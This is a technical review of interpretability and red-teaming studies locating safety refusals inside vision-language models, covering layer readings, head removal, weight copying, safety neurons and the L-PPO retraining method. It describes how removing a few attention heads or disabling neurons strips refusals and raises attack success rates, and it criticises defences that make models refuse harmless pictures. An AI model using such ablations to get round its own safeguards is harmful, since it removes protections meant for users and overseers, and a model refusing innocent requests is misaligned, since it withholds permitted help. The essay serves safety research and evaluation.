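The algorithm starts at layer 2 and finds the token with the largest gain. If that token is on a list of apology words, such as "sorry" and "apologize", the algorithm returns that layer. Otherwise it moves up a layer and repeats the check. If it never finds a match, it returns −1.

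Suppose that a model had a vocabulary of just three tokens, with these probabilities:

| Token | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Gain at layer 13 | Gain at layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| The | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Sorry | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 1.39 |

At layer 13 "The" gains most, so the search continues. At layer 14 "Sorry" gains most, and the algorithm returns 14 if no earlier layer matched. "Sure" is still the most likely token at that point, by a wide margin. The method finds the first layer where an apology word gains most, which may be well before any such word becomes the most likely token. It is also sensitive to rare tokens, because a rise from one in a million to four in a million counts as much as the rise from 0.03 to 0.12.

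In the three vision-language models that Xu and colleagues tested, the layers found this way form a limited band. The last token's attention to harmful words peaks in the same layers. However, the researchers included only texts that the model refused, and their prompt told the model to begin "Sorry but I cannot" if the input was toxic. The band therefore shows where the model carries out an instruction to apologise, and refusals without that instruction might arise in other layers.

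Another problem is that the vocabulary head works best on the layer it was built for. Wang and colleagues decoded the top five tokens at every layer and counted how many were readable words. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, the share of readable words fluctuated until about layer 15 and then rose steadily, while in Qwen-VL the steady rise began after layer 18. If a refusal were already determined by layer 10, a search for "sorry" might not detect it until several layers later, when the states become easier to translate into words.

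### A score that mixes harm with refusal

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, also applied the vocabulary head to every layer, but they scored a whole list of words at once. They collected words that often appear when a model refuses harmful requests with images, then added related words that ranked among the top five at any layer. The *refusal vector* $r$ has a 1 for each of the $n$ tokens on the resulting list $R$ and a 0 for every other token. If $u_\ell$ holds the vocabulary scores at layer $\ell$, before softmax, the layer's score is the cosine similarity

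$$F_\ell = \frac{u_\ell \cdot r}{\lVert u_\ell \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{x \in R} u_{\ell,x}}{\lVert u_\ell \rVert}$$

The score is high when the listed tokens have high scores compared with the whole vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues averaged the score over six unsafe prompts and over six safe ones, then took the difference. The difference rises in the middle layers of the language model and falls towards the end. In LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, it exceeds its final-layer value from layer 16 to layer 29, counting from 0. This is further evidence that the signal appears before the output.

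It is less clear what the signal measures. Only about a quarter of the 20 published tokens express apology or regret. Most of the others describe danger or wrongdoing, such as "illegal", "deadly" and "criminal". A model preparing to explain a crime might well score these words higher too. The signal probably reflects recognition of harm at least as much as refusal, so its decline near the end needn't mean that the model is becoming more willing to comply. The model may just be replacing words about danger with the words of its answer, whatever that answer is.

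The shape of the curve could also depend partly on the use of cosine similarity. Adding the same number to every vocabulary score changes the cosine similarity but not the probabilities. Subtracting the safe prompts' average removes such a shift only if it affects both kinds of prompt equally.

The score detects harmful inputs well. For LLaVA-1.6, a random harmful input scored higher than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time on MM-SafetyBench and 86.8% of the time on XSTest. The XSTest figure is probably the better guide to how well it recognises harm, because XSTest's harmless questions sound dangerous, while the harmless inputs used with MM-SafetyBench came from a general test of visual skills.

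Jiang and colleagues also found that the signal was weaker for jailbreak prompts and peaked in later layers. It peaked later still when the prompt came with a generated picture. They suggest that interpreting the picture delays the model's safety response. A simpler explanation is that these prompts state the harm less directly, so the model needs more layers to infer what the user wants.

One test changed the model itself, multiplying the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.1. On a set of harmless questions containing suspicious words, each paired with a harmless picture, refusals rose from 33 to 47. This shows that the layers can influence refusal, but every extra refusal was a mistake. The test can't show that these layers matter more than others, because it didn't apply the same change to layers outside the range.

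### Why refusals of text don't carry over to pictures

Xu and colleagues used their readings to explain why a model that refuses a harmful text may accept a picture of the same thing. They gathered 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography. They used LLaVA-NeXT to caption each picture, then asked models to describe the toxic content of either the picture or the caption. The table gives the percentage of inputs for which LLaMA-2-7B, used as a judge, did not consider the model's response toxic.

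| Model | Gun captions | Gun pictures | Alcohol captions | Alcohol pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 51.9 | 2.0 | 32.0 | 0.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 39.3 | 0.8 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.9 | 5.7 | 83.3 | 5.5 |

Mistral-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.6, refused 52.5% of the gun captions when tested alone. Training it to use pictures therefore left its refusals of text almost unchanged, but those refusals didn't extend to the pictures.

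To find out why, Xu and colleagues averaged the language model's hidden states at each layer over all of an image's tokens and over its caption's tokens, then measured the cosine similarity between the two averages. In the layers where apology words begin to rise for text, the similarity was well below the score that CLIP gives the same pairs. They concluded that pictures reach these layers in a form the layers can't recognise as harmful. The comparison with CLIP is weak evidence, because the two similarities come from different networks, and a value of 0.3 could be high in one and low in the other.

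Their intervention is more persuasive. At layer $j$, they added the caption's average state to the state of every image token:

$$I_j^k \;\leftarrow\; I_j^k + \mathrm{mean}(T_j)$$

$I_j^k$ is the state of the $k$-th image token, and $T_j$ is the set of states for the caption's tokens. The model refused harmful pictures more often after the change, and the increase was largest when the researchers made it in the band of layers identified earlier. This fits their explanation, but the change also gives the model the caption's content. The model might refuse because it now has a description in a form close to text, just as it refuses the caption alone. Adding the state of an unrelated caption would have shown how much of the effect depends on the caption's meaning.

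The explanation also covers only cases where the harm is in the picture. It can't account for the failed refusals in Bachu and colleagues' trials, which used harmless pictures, although the general shift in hidden states that Liu, Shang and colleagues measured could still contribute to those failures.

### Training picture states to resemble caption states

Xu and colleagues' remedy, text-guided alignment, changes how a vision-language model learns to use pictures. For each training picture, LLaVA-1.5-13B writes a caption, and a search system retrieves a related text from a large collection. The model first processes the caption, and the training program stores its hidden states. It then processes the retrieved text, the picture and the instruction together. With $\bar I_j$, $\bar C_j$ and $\bar R_j$ for the average states of the picture, caption and retrieved text at layer $j$, the added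 loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \sum_j \Big[ -\cos(\bar I_j, \bar C_j) + \log\big(1 + e^{\cos(\bar R_j, \bar C_j) - \cos(\bar I_j, \bar C_j)}\big) \Big]$$

The first term pulls the picture's states at every layer towards those of its caption. The second term raises the loss when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the picture is, which discourages the model from copying text that only partly matches. Training also keeps the usual loss for predicting the answer.

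The new model, built on Mistral-7B, refused 30.8% of gun pictures, 17.9% of alcohol pictures and 9.5% of bloody ones. LLaVA-1.6 with the same language model refused 2.0%, 0.3% and 0.6%. The new model still refused gun pictures far less often than Mistral refused gun captions (52.5%). Ordinary performance did not drop, with 71.7% accuracy on ScienceQA compared with 67.9% for a version of LLaVA-1.5 that the researchers trained on Mistral.

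Starting from a language model with extra safety training on text was less effective. When Xu and colleagues put such a model through the normal LLaVA procedure, the resulting model refused only 10.9% of gun pictures. This supports the view that the connection between pictures and text was a large part of the problem.

Some refusals might be responses to the retrieved texts, since the search collection included 5,000 harmful texts and the model can receive a retrieved text in normal use as well as in training. But giving retrieved texts to the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 made no significant difference, and even without retrieved texts the new model was safer than LLaVA-1.5.

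The task itself is a more serious problem, because describing a photograph of a gun isn't harmful, and someone with poor eyesight might have good reason to ask for a description. In the printed examples, the user asks only for a description of the scene. The new model refused to describe a man drinking beer and a hand holding a cigarette, and the scoring counts such refusals as successful defences. Xu and colleagues report no separate refusal rate for innocent pictures of similar things, such as a kitchen knife beside vegetables. Most of the improvement on alcohol, from 0.3% to 17.9%, could therefore be mistaken refusals. The improvement shows that behaviour learned from text has carried over to pictures, but the model may only have learned to avoid certain subjects.

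Newer models do refuse many harmful pictures when tested on a better task, one where complying could do real harm, but written words still trigger refusals more reliably. Li and colleagues, who tested ten recent models with blank images, also showed them harmful pictures with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. Refusal rates ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, and eight of the ten models refused more than 55% of the time. When the harmful content appeared as written words inside the picture, all ten refused at least 61.7% of the time.

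### Blocking attention and removing heads

Researchers have to interfere with a model to test whether it uses the signals found by reading its activations. The methods range from hiding a few words to blocking a layer's causal effect, as recent work on Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision does.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the harmful words in each text, then stopped the language model from attending to those words in five layers at a time. Refusals fell most when the blocked layers were those where apology words begin to rise. Blocking other groups of five reduced refusals less, so the effect doesn't come from just any disruption. This gives some causal support to the band found by reading the layers. However, the test locates where the model picks up information from the harmful words, and later layers could still turn that information into a decision.

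Wang and colleagues removed *attention heads*, the separate units that carry out self-attention within a layer. To choose which heads to remove, they took 100 harmful inputs that the model had refused and found the main direction of its final-layer states across those inputs. They then removed one head at a time and ranked the heads by how far each removal turned that direction, with the largest angle marking the most important head. They repeated this with 100 harmless questions and excluded from their selection any head that ranked high on both lists.

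Removing the top five heads made the models answer many requests they had refused. The attack success rate rose by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 67 in MiniGPT-v2-7B and 47 on average across the three models tested. But the test included only requests that the models had refused, so the rate could only go up. It also identified refusals by their phrasing, so a nonsensical answer would have counted as compliance. Wang and colleagues don't report the effect of removing five random heads, which would show how much of the rise comes from general damage. The refusals were also unusual cases, since LLaVA-1.5 refused only about 2% of MM-SafetyBench in the main tests.

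They concluded that safety depends mainly on early layers, and that a model classifies an input as safe or unsafe before it has fully processed its meaning. Their readings suggest that harmful and harmless inputs separate most clearly around layer 15 and mix again later. The way they chose the heads may partly explain why the safety heads appear in early layers, because a change in an early layer passes through more later layers and has more chances to grow before it reaches the final states. Dropping heads that also matter for harmless questions only partly corrects for this.

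Their repair uses the richer states of layer 15 to improve layer 13. At each position, it replaces the earlier state $h_{13}$ with its projection onto the later one:

$$h_{13} \;\leftarrow\; \frac{h_{13} \cdot h_{15}}{h_{15} \cdot h_{15}}\; h_{15}$$

A linear probe then classifies the input from the model's first output scores, and the system refuses if the probe detects harm. With LLaVA-1.5, this reduced the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 97.9% to 0.6%. Most of that reduction comes from the probe, which detected 97.5% of the harmful inputs without the projection and 99.4% with it. The projection mattered more on VLGuard, another set of harmful and harmless image inputs, where it raised the detection rate from 59.2% to 94.4%. The probe decides whether to refuse, so neither result shows that the model itself became better at refusing.

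### Moving refusals from one model to another

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) added safety to models instead of removing it, by copying selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used two pairs of text-only models, and most of their detailed results come from RealSafe-R1-7B and its partner, which each have 28 layers. For the larger test, they chose 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered, and 100 harmless requests that the safety-trained model also refused.

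| Weights copied from the safe model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All feed-forward weights | 61 | 33 |
| First five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |
| First half of the network | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the network | 44 | 7 |

Copying the last five layers worked no better than copying the first five or the middle five, which is hard to reconcile with refusal being located at the output. Copying the feed-forward networks transferred far more refusals than copying attention, but also far more mistakes. The feed-forward networks have several times as many weights as attention in these models, so copying them is a much larger change.

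Zong and colleagues copied the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, then searched for the best combination by adding one block at a time. They ran the search on three sets of requests for each of two pairs of models, and layers 8 to 11, counting from 0, came first in all six searches. Copied alone, this block produced only 13 refusals out of 100, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23. In the second pair of models, it never produced more than two refusals out of 30. It may be the best single block to start with, but most of the transferred refusals required copying several blocks together.

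The blocks also interfered with one another. In the larger test, adding six blocks in the best order raised refusals from 13 to 64, but adding the seventh lowered them to 61. Adding more safety-trained weights doesn't always make a mixed model safer, perhaps because each block learned to work with neighbours that the mixed model lacks.

### Safety neurons for text and pictures

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed search, which examined individual *neurons* (single numbers inside a layer). For each of their ten models, they started with about a million neurons and kept the roughly 2,000 whose values differed most between harmful requests the model refused and safe requests it answered. They tested the strongest candidates by setting one neuron at a time to its average value on safe requests and measuring how much the probability of a refusal's first word fell. A neuron passed only if its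 effect stood out from those of 300 control neurons.

The importance of one part of a network can be hard to detect, because other parts may take over when it fails. The researchers therefore disabled the neurons they had found and searched again, for three rounds in all. The first round alone found only 38% to 78% of the final set.

Each model had between 48 and 130 text safety neurons, mostly in the feed-forward networks of the middle layers. Disabling them reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on new requests from the same sources and by 2 to 21 points on a separate test set, but changed MMLU scores by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. This is the strongest evidence here that particular parts of a language model cause refusals, because the search included control neurons and the damage was specific to refusals.

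Disabling the neurons sometimes removed the standard refusal wording without removing the refusal. In Qwen3.5-9B, it reduced the number of answers containing that wording about eleven times as much as it reduced the number that a judge considered refusals, and most answers still declined to help. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the two numbers fell by similar amounts, so its neurons seem to affect the decision to refuse.

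The same search with harmful pictures found between zero and nine neurons per model. Disabling them lowered refusals of pictures from the same sources by up to 40 points, but changed refusals of pictures from other sources by at most 6.3 points. These neurons probably respond to features of particular collections. Disabling the text neurons worked better, even for pictures. When the request was neutral and only the picture was harmful, refusals fell by 20 points on average. Refusing a harmful picture therefore seems to depend partly on the neurons involved in refusing harmful text.

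Li and colleagues also looked for *directions*, patterns across many neurons that separate harmful from safe inputs. They removed the strongest directions from the hidden states and counted refusal phrases. They concluded that five directions capture text safety, whereas visual safety needs at least 50. The table shows how many percentage points refusals fell in Qwen2.5-VL-7B after this removal and after removing the same number of random directions.

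| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Pictures | Pictures, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

These numbers don't support the conclusion very well. For text, the effect levels off after five directions, but by then refusals have fallen by only 5 points. The method weakens text safety so little that it can't show how many directions text safety occupies. For pictures, removing one direction has an effect 25 points beyond the random result, and removing 50 has an effect 28 points beyond it. Much of the apparent growth therefore comes from removing more directions, whichever ones they are.

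In the other three models with picture results, removing 50 directions lowered refusals by 9 to 35 points more than removing five did, but these models have no random comparison. The claim about text looks sounder in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, where removing five directions lowered refusals by 48 points and removing 50 lowered them by 52. That model refused too few harmful pictures to allow a comparison. The small number of transferable visual neurons is better evidence that visual safety is spread out, though Li and colleagues do not claim that all of it is.

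### Do the studies disagree?

The studies describe the location of safety in quite different terms.

| Study | What the researchers did | Where they place safety |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Read apology words, then hid harmful words | A limited band of layers |
| Jiang and colleagues | Read words about harm and refusal | Layers 16 to 29 of 32 |
| Wang and colleagues | Removed attention heads | Early layers, including layer 13 of 32 |
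| Zong and colleagues | Copied weights into a less safe model | Several blocks, with layers 8 to 11 first |
| Li and colleagues | Disabled single neurons | Middle layers for text, no clear place for pictures |

Some of the disagreement is only about what to call the layers. Wang and colleagues call layer 13 of 32 "early", but it is about two fifths of the way through the network, which many people would call the middle.

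Differences in method explain the gap between layer 13 and layers 16 to 29 better than differences between the models do, because LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B have closely related language models with 32 layers each. Removing a head shows where the model does something that a refusal depends on, while a vocabulary reading shows where the result becomes readable as words. Both findings could be right about the same refusal if a head in layer 13 gathers information about a harmful request and the word "illegal" doesn't become readable until layer 16 or later.

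The conflict over attention and feed-forward networks may have a similar explanation. Copying weights can show only what safety training changed. Both models in a pair have attention heads that carry information from one word to another, and a refusal may depend on these heads even if safety training hardly altered them. Removing such a head would then disrupt refusals, even though copying it into the other model would not add any.

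The studies also measure different mixes of three separate steps: recognising that a request is harmful, deciding to refuse, and producing an apology. Li and Harris's finding that recognition and refusal use different layers supports this separation. So does the LLaVA-1.5 probe, which detected harm from the model's output scores even though the model almost never refused. Language models probably gather evidence of harm by the middle layers and, if they refuse, turn it into a refusal over the following ones. The last layers matter for the wording, but these experiments give little reason to think that safety is confined to them.

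None of these experiments measured the image encoder. In every experiment with pictures, the encoder supplied its normal features, and the researchers then read or changed the language model. Li and colleagues list vision encoders among the parts they did not examine, and Zong and colleagues' models have no encoder. Refusal in Qwen2.5-VL-7B depends on 105 neurons, but that finding doesn't show whether those neurons would still respond to a harmful request if the picture's features came from an earlier encoder layer. Researchers could test this by recording the neurons during early exits while keeping the request and picture the same.

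## Retraining the language model on intermediate image features

Bachu and colleagues propose a repair called L-PPO, which gives the language model image features from a chosen encoder layer, scores the finished answers, and uses gradients to determine which weights to change. This means nobody needs to know which neurons or layers produce a refusal. Harmful answers became less common on all three test sets, but the published results don't show how much of the improvement depends on training with those particular features. The paper's theoretical guarantee also doesn't hold for the procedure the researchers used.

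### One training step

Suppose the chosen layer is 9. Training starts with a harmful request $x$ and a harmless picture from RedTeam-2K. The language model writes an answer $y$ using the picture's layer-9 features. The reward model scores the request and answer without the picture as input. The training program then subtracts the KL penalty from this score to get $R = r(x, y) - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}$. It starts $\beta$ at 0.2 and adjusts it during training.

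Some requests are easier to answer well than others, so the program compares each result with a prediction. A *value model*, here one extra linear layer on top of the language model, predicts the score $V$ that the model can expect. The *advantage* $\hat A$ measures how much better the result was than the prediction, so in the simplest case it is $R - V$. To credit individual tokens, Bachu and colleagues use a standard method called generalised advantage estimation:

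$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is everything the model has received or written before token $t$, $r_t$ is the reward at that token, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With a low $\lambda$, the estimate relies more on the value model's predictions, which makes it less noisy but more biased.

The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If $K_t$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the quantity to maximise is

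$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(K_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(K_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right], \qquad K_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid P(e_l), x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid P(e_l), x, y_{<t})}$$

The clip function keeps $K_t$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The only difference from ordinary PPO is that $e_l$ replaces $e_L$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a refusal gets a reward of 0.9 and has a KL divergence of 1.5. With $\beta = 0.2$, $R$ is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. If the value model predicted 0.2, the advantage is 0.4. Suppose also that the refusal's first token has an old probability of 0.10 and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a common choice. Raising the probability to 0.11 gives $K = 1.1$ and an objective of 0.44. The objective reaches 0.48 at a probability of 0.12 and stays there at higher probabilities, so beyond 0.12 this token contributes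 no gradient.

For a harmful answer with an advantage of −1.6, lowering the probability of its first token improves the objective until $K$ reaches 0.8. If other updates have instead raised $K$ to 1.3, the minimum is the unclipped value, −2.08, and the gradient still pushes the probability down. Clipping therefore stops further movement in the rewarded direction but still lets training reverse a change in the wrong direction.

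Training updates only the language model's low-rank adapters and the value model, while the encoder and projector stay frozen. It makes 20 to 30 passes over each small batch of answers. Training needed only two to four graphics cards, so trying a different layer takes fairly little compute.

### How much harm remained

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after L-PPO and the average ASR before it. All figures are percentages for LLaVA-1.5, the only model that Bachu and colleagues retrained.

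| Requests | Judge | Early, after | Middle, after | Late, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom prompts | Llama Guard | 45.2 | 47.5 | 21.3 | 64.6 | 38.0 |
| Custom prompts | Human raters | 17.5 | 20.0 | 12.7 | 50.2 | 16.7 |
| Held-out red-team requests | Llama Guard | 18.4 | 9.6 | 3.5 | 50.6 | 10.5 |
| AdvBench-COCO | Llama Guard | 67.9 | 37.8 | 21.6 | 62.7 | 42.4 |
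| AdvBench-COCO | Human raters | 26.9 | 16.7 | 9.9 | 62.5 | 17.8 |

The average, as measured by Llama Guard, fell by 40 points on the held-out red-team requests, 27 on the custom prompts and 20 on AdvBench-COCO. The largest drop was on the set most like the training data, which would be expected if part of what the model learned was specific to those kinds of request. The other two sets may not be entirely new to the model either. Both come from AdvBench, RedTeam-2K also includes some AdvBench requests, and the paper describes no check for overlap.

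When the retrained model used early-layer features, Llama Guard still flagged its answers to 67.9% of AdvBench-COCO requests. Bachu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at early layers to incomplete and incoherent answers, which differ from the text the reward model was trained to score. This explanation fits the results on AdvBench-COCO and the red-team requests, but on the custom prompts the middle layers improved least.

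The blind human ratings are better evidence that L-PPO reduced harm. The average human rating fell by about two thirds on the custom prompts and slightly more on AdvBench-COCO. The samples were small, but the drop from 83.3% to 16.7% for the middle layers on AdvBench-COCO is too large to be noise, even with only about 17 answers, unless many of them came from the same few requests. The drop from 29.5% to 17.5% for the early layers on the custom prompts could easily be noise.

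The paper's introduction claims that ASR improved by "up to 48%", which doesn't match the largest improvement, however it is measured. Average ASR on the red-team requests fell by 79% of its original value, and late-layer ASR on those requests fell by 93%, or 45 percentage points. The closest match is the 48.9% fall in the sum of the averages for the three test sets. The same calculation for toxicity gives 34.2%, close to the claimed 33.64%. The 48% is probably an overall relative reduction described as a maximum. It doesn't mean that ASR fell by 48 percentage points.

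In the university's announcement, *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring*, Bernstein (2025) went further and wrote that the retrained model "reliably refused" dangerous requests even with only a fraction of its original architecture. An average ASR of 38% or 42% is not reliable refusal, and even the lower human figures imply that about one answer in six was harmful.

The printed examples also show mixed results. At layer 22, the retrained model clearly refused the harassment request it had answered before. At layer 17, it still gave instructions in response to a request about drug equipment. At layer 15, its response to a request for help with a website about making a gun changed from practical advice to a statement that making one was possible. Bachu and colleagues reasonably call this a partial improvement, since the new answer isn't a refusal but gives the user nothing useful.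 Llama Guard flagged a similar empty answer elsewhere, so its results may understate how much L-PPO reduced the usefulness of harmful answers.

### Does training on the early features matter?

These results compare a model trained with L-PPO to one given no further safety training. To show that the choice of layer matters, Bachu and colleagues would also have needed to run ordinary PPO with features from layer 23, then test that model at the early exits. They report no such run. This is a major gap, because that run would be the most direct test of whether safety training on default-layer features protects the other layers.

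Ordinary PPO might well have helped. After L-PPO, the ASR on the red-team requests with late-layer features fell from nearly half to 3.5%. Because LLaVA-1.5 had so little safety training, L-PPO may have mostly taught it to refuse requests it would have answered even without an early exit, rather than restored refusals that an early exit had removed. If so, ordinary PPO on layer 23 might have lowered the ASR at layer 9 too. If it didn't, that would be strong evidence for the blind spot that Bachu and colleagues describe.

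They do compare L-PPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same collection of requests, testing both on the custom prompts.

| Method | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.4 | 70.0 | 48.5 | 64.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2 | 69.0 | 45.2 | 55.1 |
| L-PPO | 45.2 | 47.5 | 21.3 | 38.0 |

Fine-tuning did nearly as well as L-PPO at the early layers and changed little at the others. Bachu and colleagues suspect that training the model to copy reference answers token by token made it overfit, or learn the training examples too closely to generalise. In their printed example, the fine-tuned model starts to comply with a request, while the L-PPO model responds that it isn't sure what the user is asking.

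The comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning works better, because the paper doesn't state where the reference answers came from, how long the fine-tuning ran, or which image layer supplied the features. If the fine-tuned model was trained on default features and the L-PPO model on features from the layer under test, the two models differ in layer as well as method. The test also used only the ten custom requests, so the 17-point gap between the averages could amount to fewer than two requests.

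### Effects on ordinary use

L-PPO had little measurable effect on the model's answers to harmless questions. Average accuracy on VQA-v2 fell from 48.7% to 48.2%. With late-layer features, where the model is most useful, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 73.3%. Bachu and colleagues also used a separate reward model to score the usefulness of the answers. The average score fell slightly, from −2.31 to −2.50, with the largest drop at the middle layers.

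Refusals of safe XSTest questions fell from 4.7% to 4.0% on average. With 150 questions, that is about one fewer refusal per layer, which is too small to call an improvement. But it is evidence that the model did not become safer simply by refusing everything. Most of the fall came from the early layers, where refusals dropped from 8.4% to 6.5%. Refusals with late-layer features rose slightly, from 2.9% to 3.2%.

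These checks don't cover longer conversations, reading text in images, or the other tasks in LLaVA-1.5's original training, so damage there could have gone unnoticed.

### What the improvement guarantee assumes

Bachu and colleagues also argue from theory that L-PPO "ensures a consistent reduction" in the vulnerability of the chosen layer. They rely on a result behind trust region policy optimisation, the method from which PPO developed. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward under policy $\pi$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ at each step. For a new policy $\pi'$,

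$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4M\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\rho^2$$

$L_\pi(\pi')$ estimates the new policy's performance from answers generated by the old policy. $M$ is the largest possible absolute advantage. $\rho$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token probabilities after any possible partial answer, where total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes. If the right-hand side exceeds $J(\pi)$, the new policy must be better than the old one. The bound includes a penalty because the estimate becomes less reliable as the policies differ more.

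For the bound to guarantee an improvement, the training program would have to know the advantages exactly and choose an update that makes the right-hand side larger than $J(\pi)$. L-PPO estimates the advantages from a sample of answers and never computes the right-hand side. The bound also needs $\gamma$ to be below 1. As Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out, training for language models usually applies no discount, so $\gamma$ is 1 and the penalty becomes infinite. They derive a version for answers of at most $T$ tokens with rewards no larger than $\xi$ in absolute size:

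$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; L'_\pi(\pi') - 2\,\xi\, T(T-1)\,\rho^2$$

$L'_\pi(\pi')$ is the estimated gain. This bound is valid but very weak for long answers. With $T = 200$, $\xi = 1$ and a maximum change of 0.01, or one percentage point of probability, the penalty is about 8. The true difference in reward can't exceed 2, so the bound gives no information. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would require a maximum change of about 0.001. In a more extreme example from *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an answer of 4,096 tokens with a tiny change per token has a possible error of 1,677, while the maximum reward is 1.

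Qi and colleagues derive another bound that uses the total change along a typical answer instead of the largest change. This bound is tighter for long answers, but it still requires the training program to keep the total change small.

### Why clipping doesn't provide the guarantee

The sampled token's probability ratio, which clipping uses to keep the policies close, can be a poor guide to how much the whole distribution has changed. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with two tokens. When a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, so clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, although the increase is only about one percentage point. A common token can fall by 19 percentage points, from 0.99 to 0.80, and still have a ratio of 0.808, which is within the usual limits. At the start of an answer, a shift of that size could change how often the model refuses.

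The ratio can also go beyond the limit, because clipping removes only that token's contribution to the gradient. The model shares its weights across all tokens, so updates for other tokens can keep pushing the ratio outward. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found ratios above 4 on almost all of their benchmark tasks, where the upper limit was 1.2. They also proved that keeping the sampled token's ratio within its limits doesn't limit the KL divergence, because the probability of some other token can fall to zero.

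Those experiments didn't involve language models, so the size of the problem in L-PPO is unknown. Making 20 to 30 passes over the same answers gives the policy more chances to move too far. Strict limits on the ratios would help, since *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) notes that keeping ratios between 0.5 and 2 enforces a limit on total variation. But that limit is far looser than the 0.001 in the example above. L-PPO's KL penalty discourages drift from the original model on average but doesn't cap the largest change in a single update.

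PPO often works well as a training method, and the test results suggest that it worked here. Those results are therefore the evidence for L-PPO, and the theorem adds little to them.

### When reward rises but safety doesn't

Even a valid guarantee would cover only the reward. In an appendix, Bachu and colleagues connect reward to vulnerability by defining vulnerability as *regret*, the gap between the best possible policy's reward and the current policy's reward. Under this definition, any increase in reward makes the model less vulnerable, whatever its answers contain.

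The reward model learned from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of that collection, reports that helpfulness and harmlessness act as competing objectives in training. It also reports that earlier work found that training on these preferences can lead a model to refuse harmless requests. A higher score could therefore reflect a more helpful answer, a safer one, or a style the human raters liked.

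After L-PPO, the layers with the highest average reward on the red-team requests also had the highest share of harmful answers, as classified by Llama Guard. The average reward was 0.46 for the early layers, 0.27 for the middle layers and 0.20 for the late layers, while the ASRs were 18.4%, 9.6% and 3.5%. Llama Guard's errors on broken answers might explain some of this, but the ranking does not support using reward as a measure of safety. Bachu and colleagues nevertheless call average reward the most suitable of their metrics. It is also a poor choice for judging L-PPO because L-PPO trains the model to raise that score.

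### One layer at a time

Bachu and colleagues describe training for "a specific intermediate layer" and write in their limitations section that L-PPO works layer by layer, so they probably trained a separate adapter for each layer and tested it with features from that layer. However, they never state the number of adapters, and their pseudocode gives the layer the same index as the training round, which could mean that the layer changes between rounds.

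If there was one adapter per layer, the "after" averages are taken over separate models, each tested on the features it was trained with, so they don't show that any one model is safe at all 24 exits. A developer who used the layer-9 adapter would have no published figure for how it behaves at layer 10 or at layer 23, the default.

Let $J_l(\pi)$ be the average reward when the image features come from layer $l$. Training on layer 9 aims to raise $J_9$, and the improvement bound for that training contains no term for $J_{23}$, so it gives no guarantee about layer 23. The same adapter weights process features from every layer, so training on layer 9 will almost certainly change the answers at layer 23 as well. Those answers could improve if the model learns to recognise harmful requests whatever the picture looks like, or get worse if the adapter depends on something peculiar to layer-9 features.

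Researchers could find out without any new training by testing each of the adapters for layers 9, 16 and 23 with features from all three layers. Similar results throughout would mean that the model had learned a general refusal, and that a single adapter might be enough. If each adapter worked only on its own layer, L-PPO would help developers who know in advance which layer they will use, but would do little for those who change the layer without retraining the model.

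Training on all layers at once would address that problem. Bachu and colleagues did not try it because each encoder layer represents images differently, and they worried that a single adapter would weaken the protection at individual layers and make the model less useful. They suggested transferring knowledge between layers as future work. Their concern is reasonable, since a rank-8 adapter can make only limited changes, but they report no experiment that tests it.

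A simple version would choose a layer at random for each training batch and maximise a weighted average:

$$\sum_l w_l\, J_l(\pi), \qquad \sum_l w_l = 1$$

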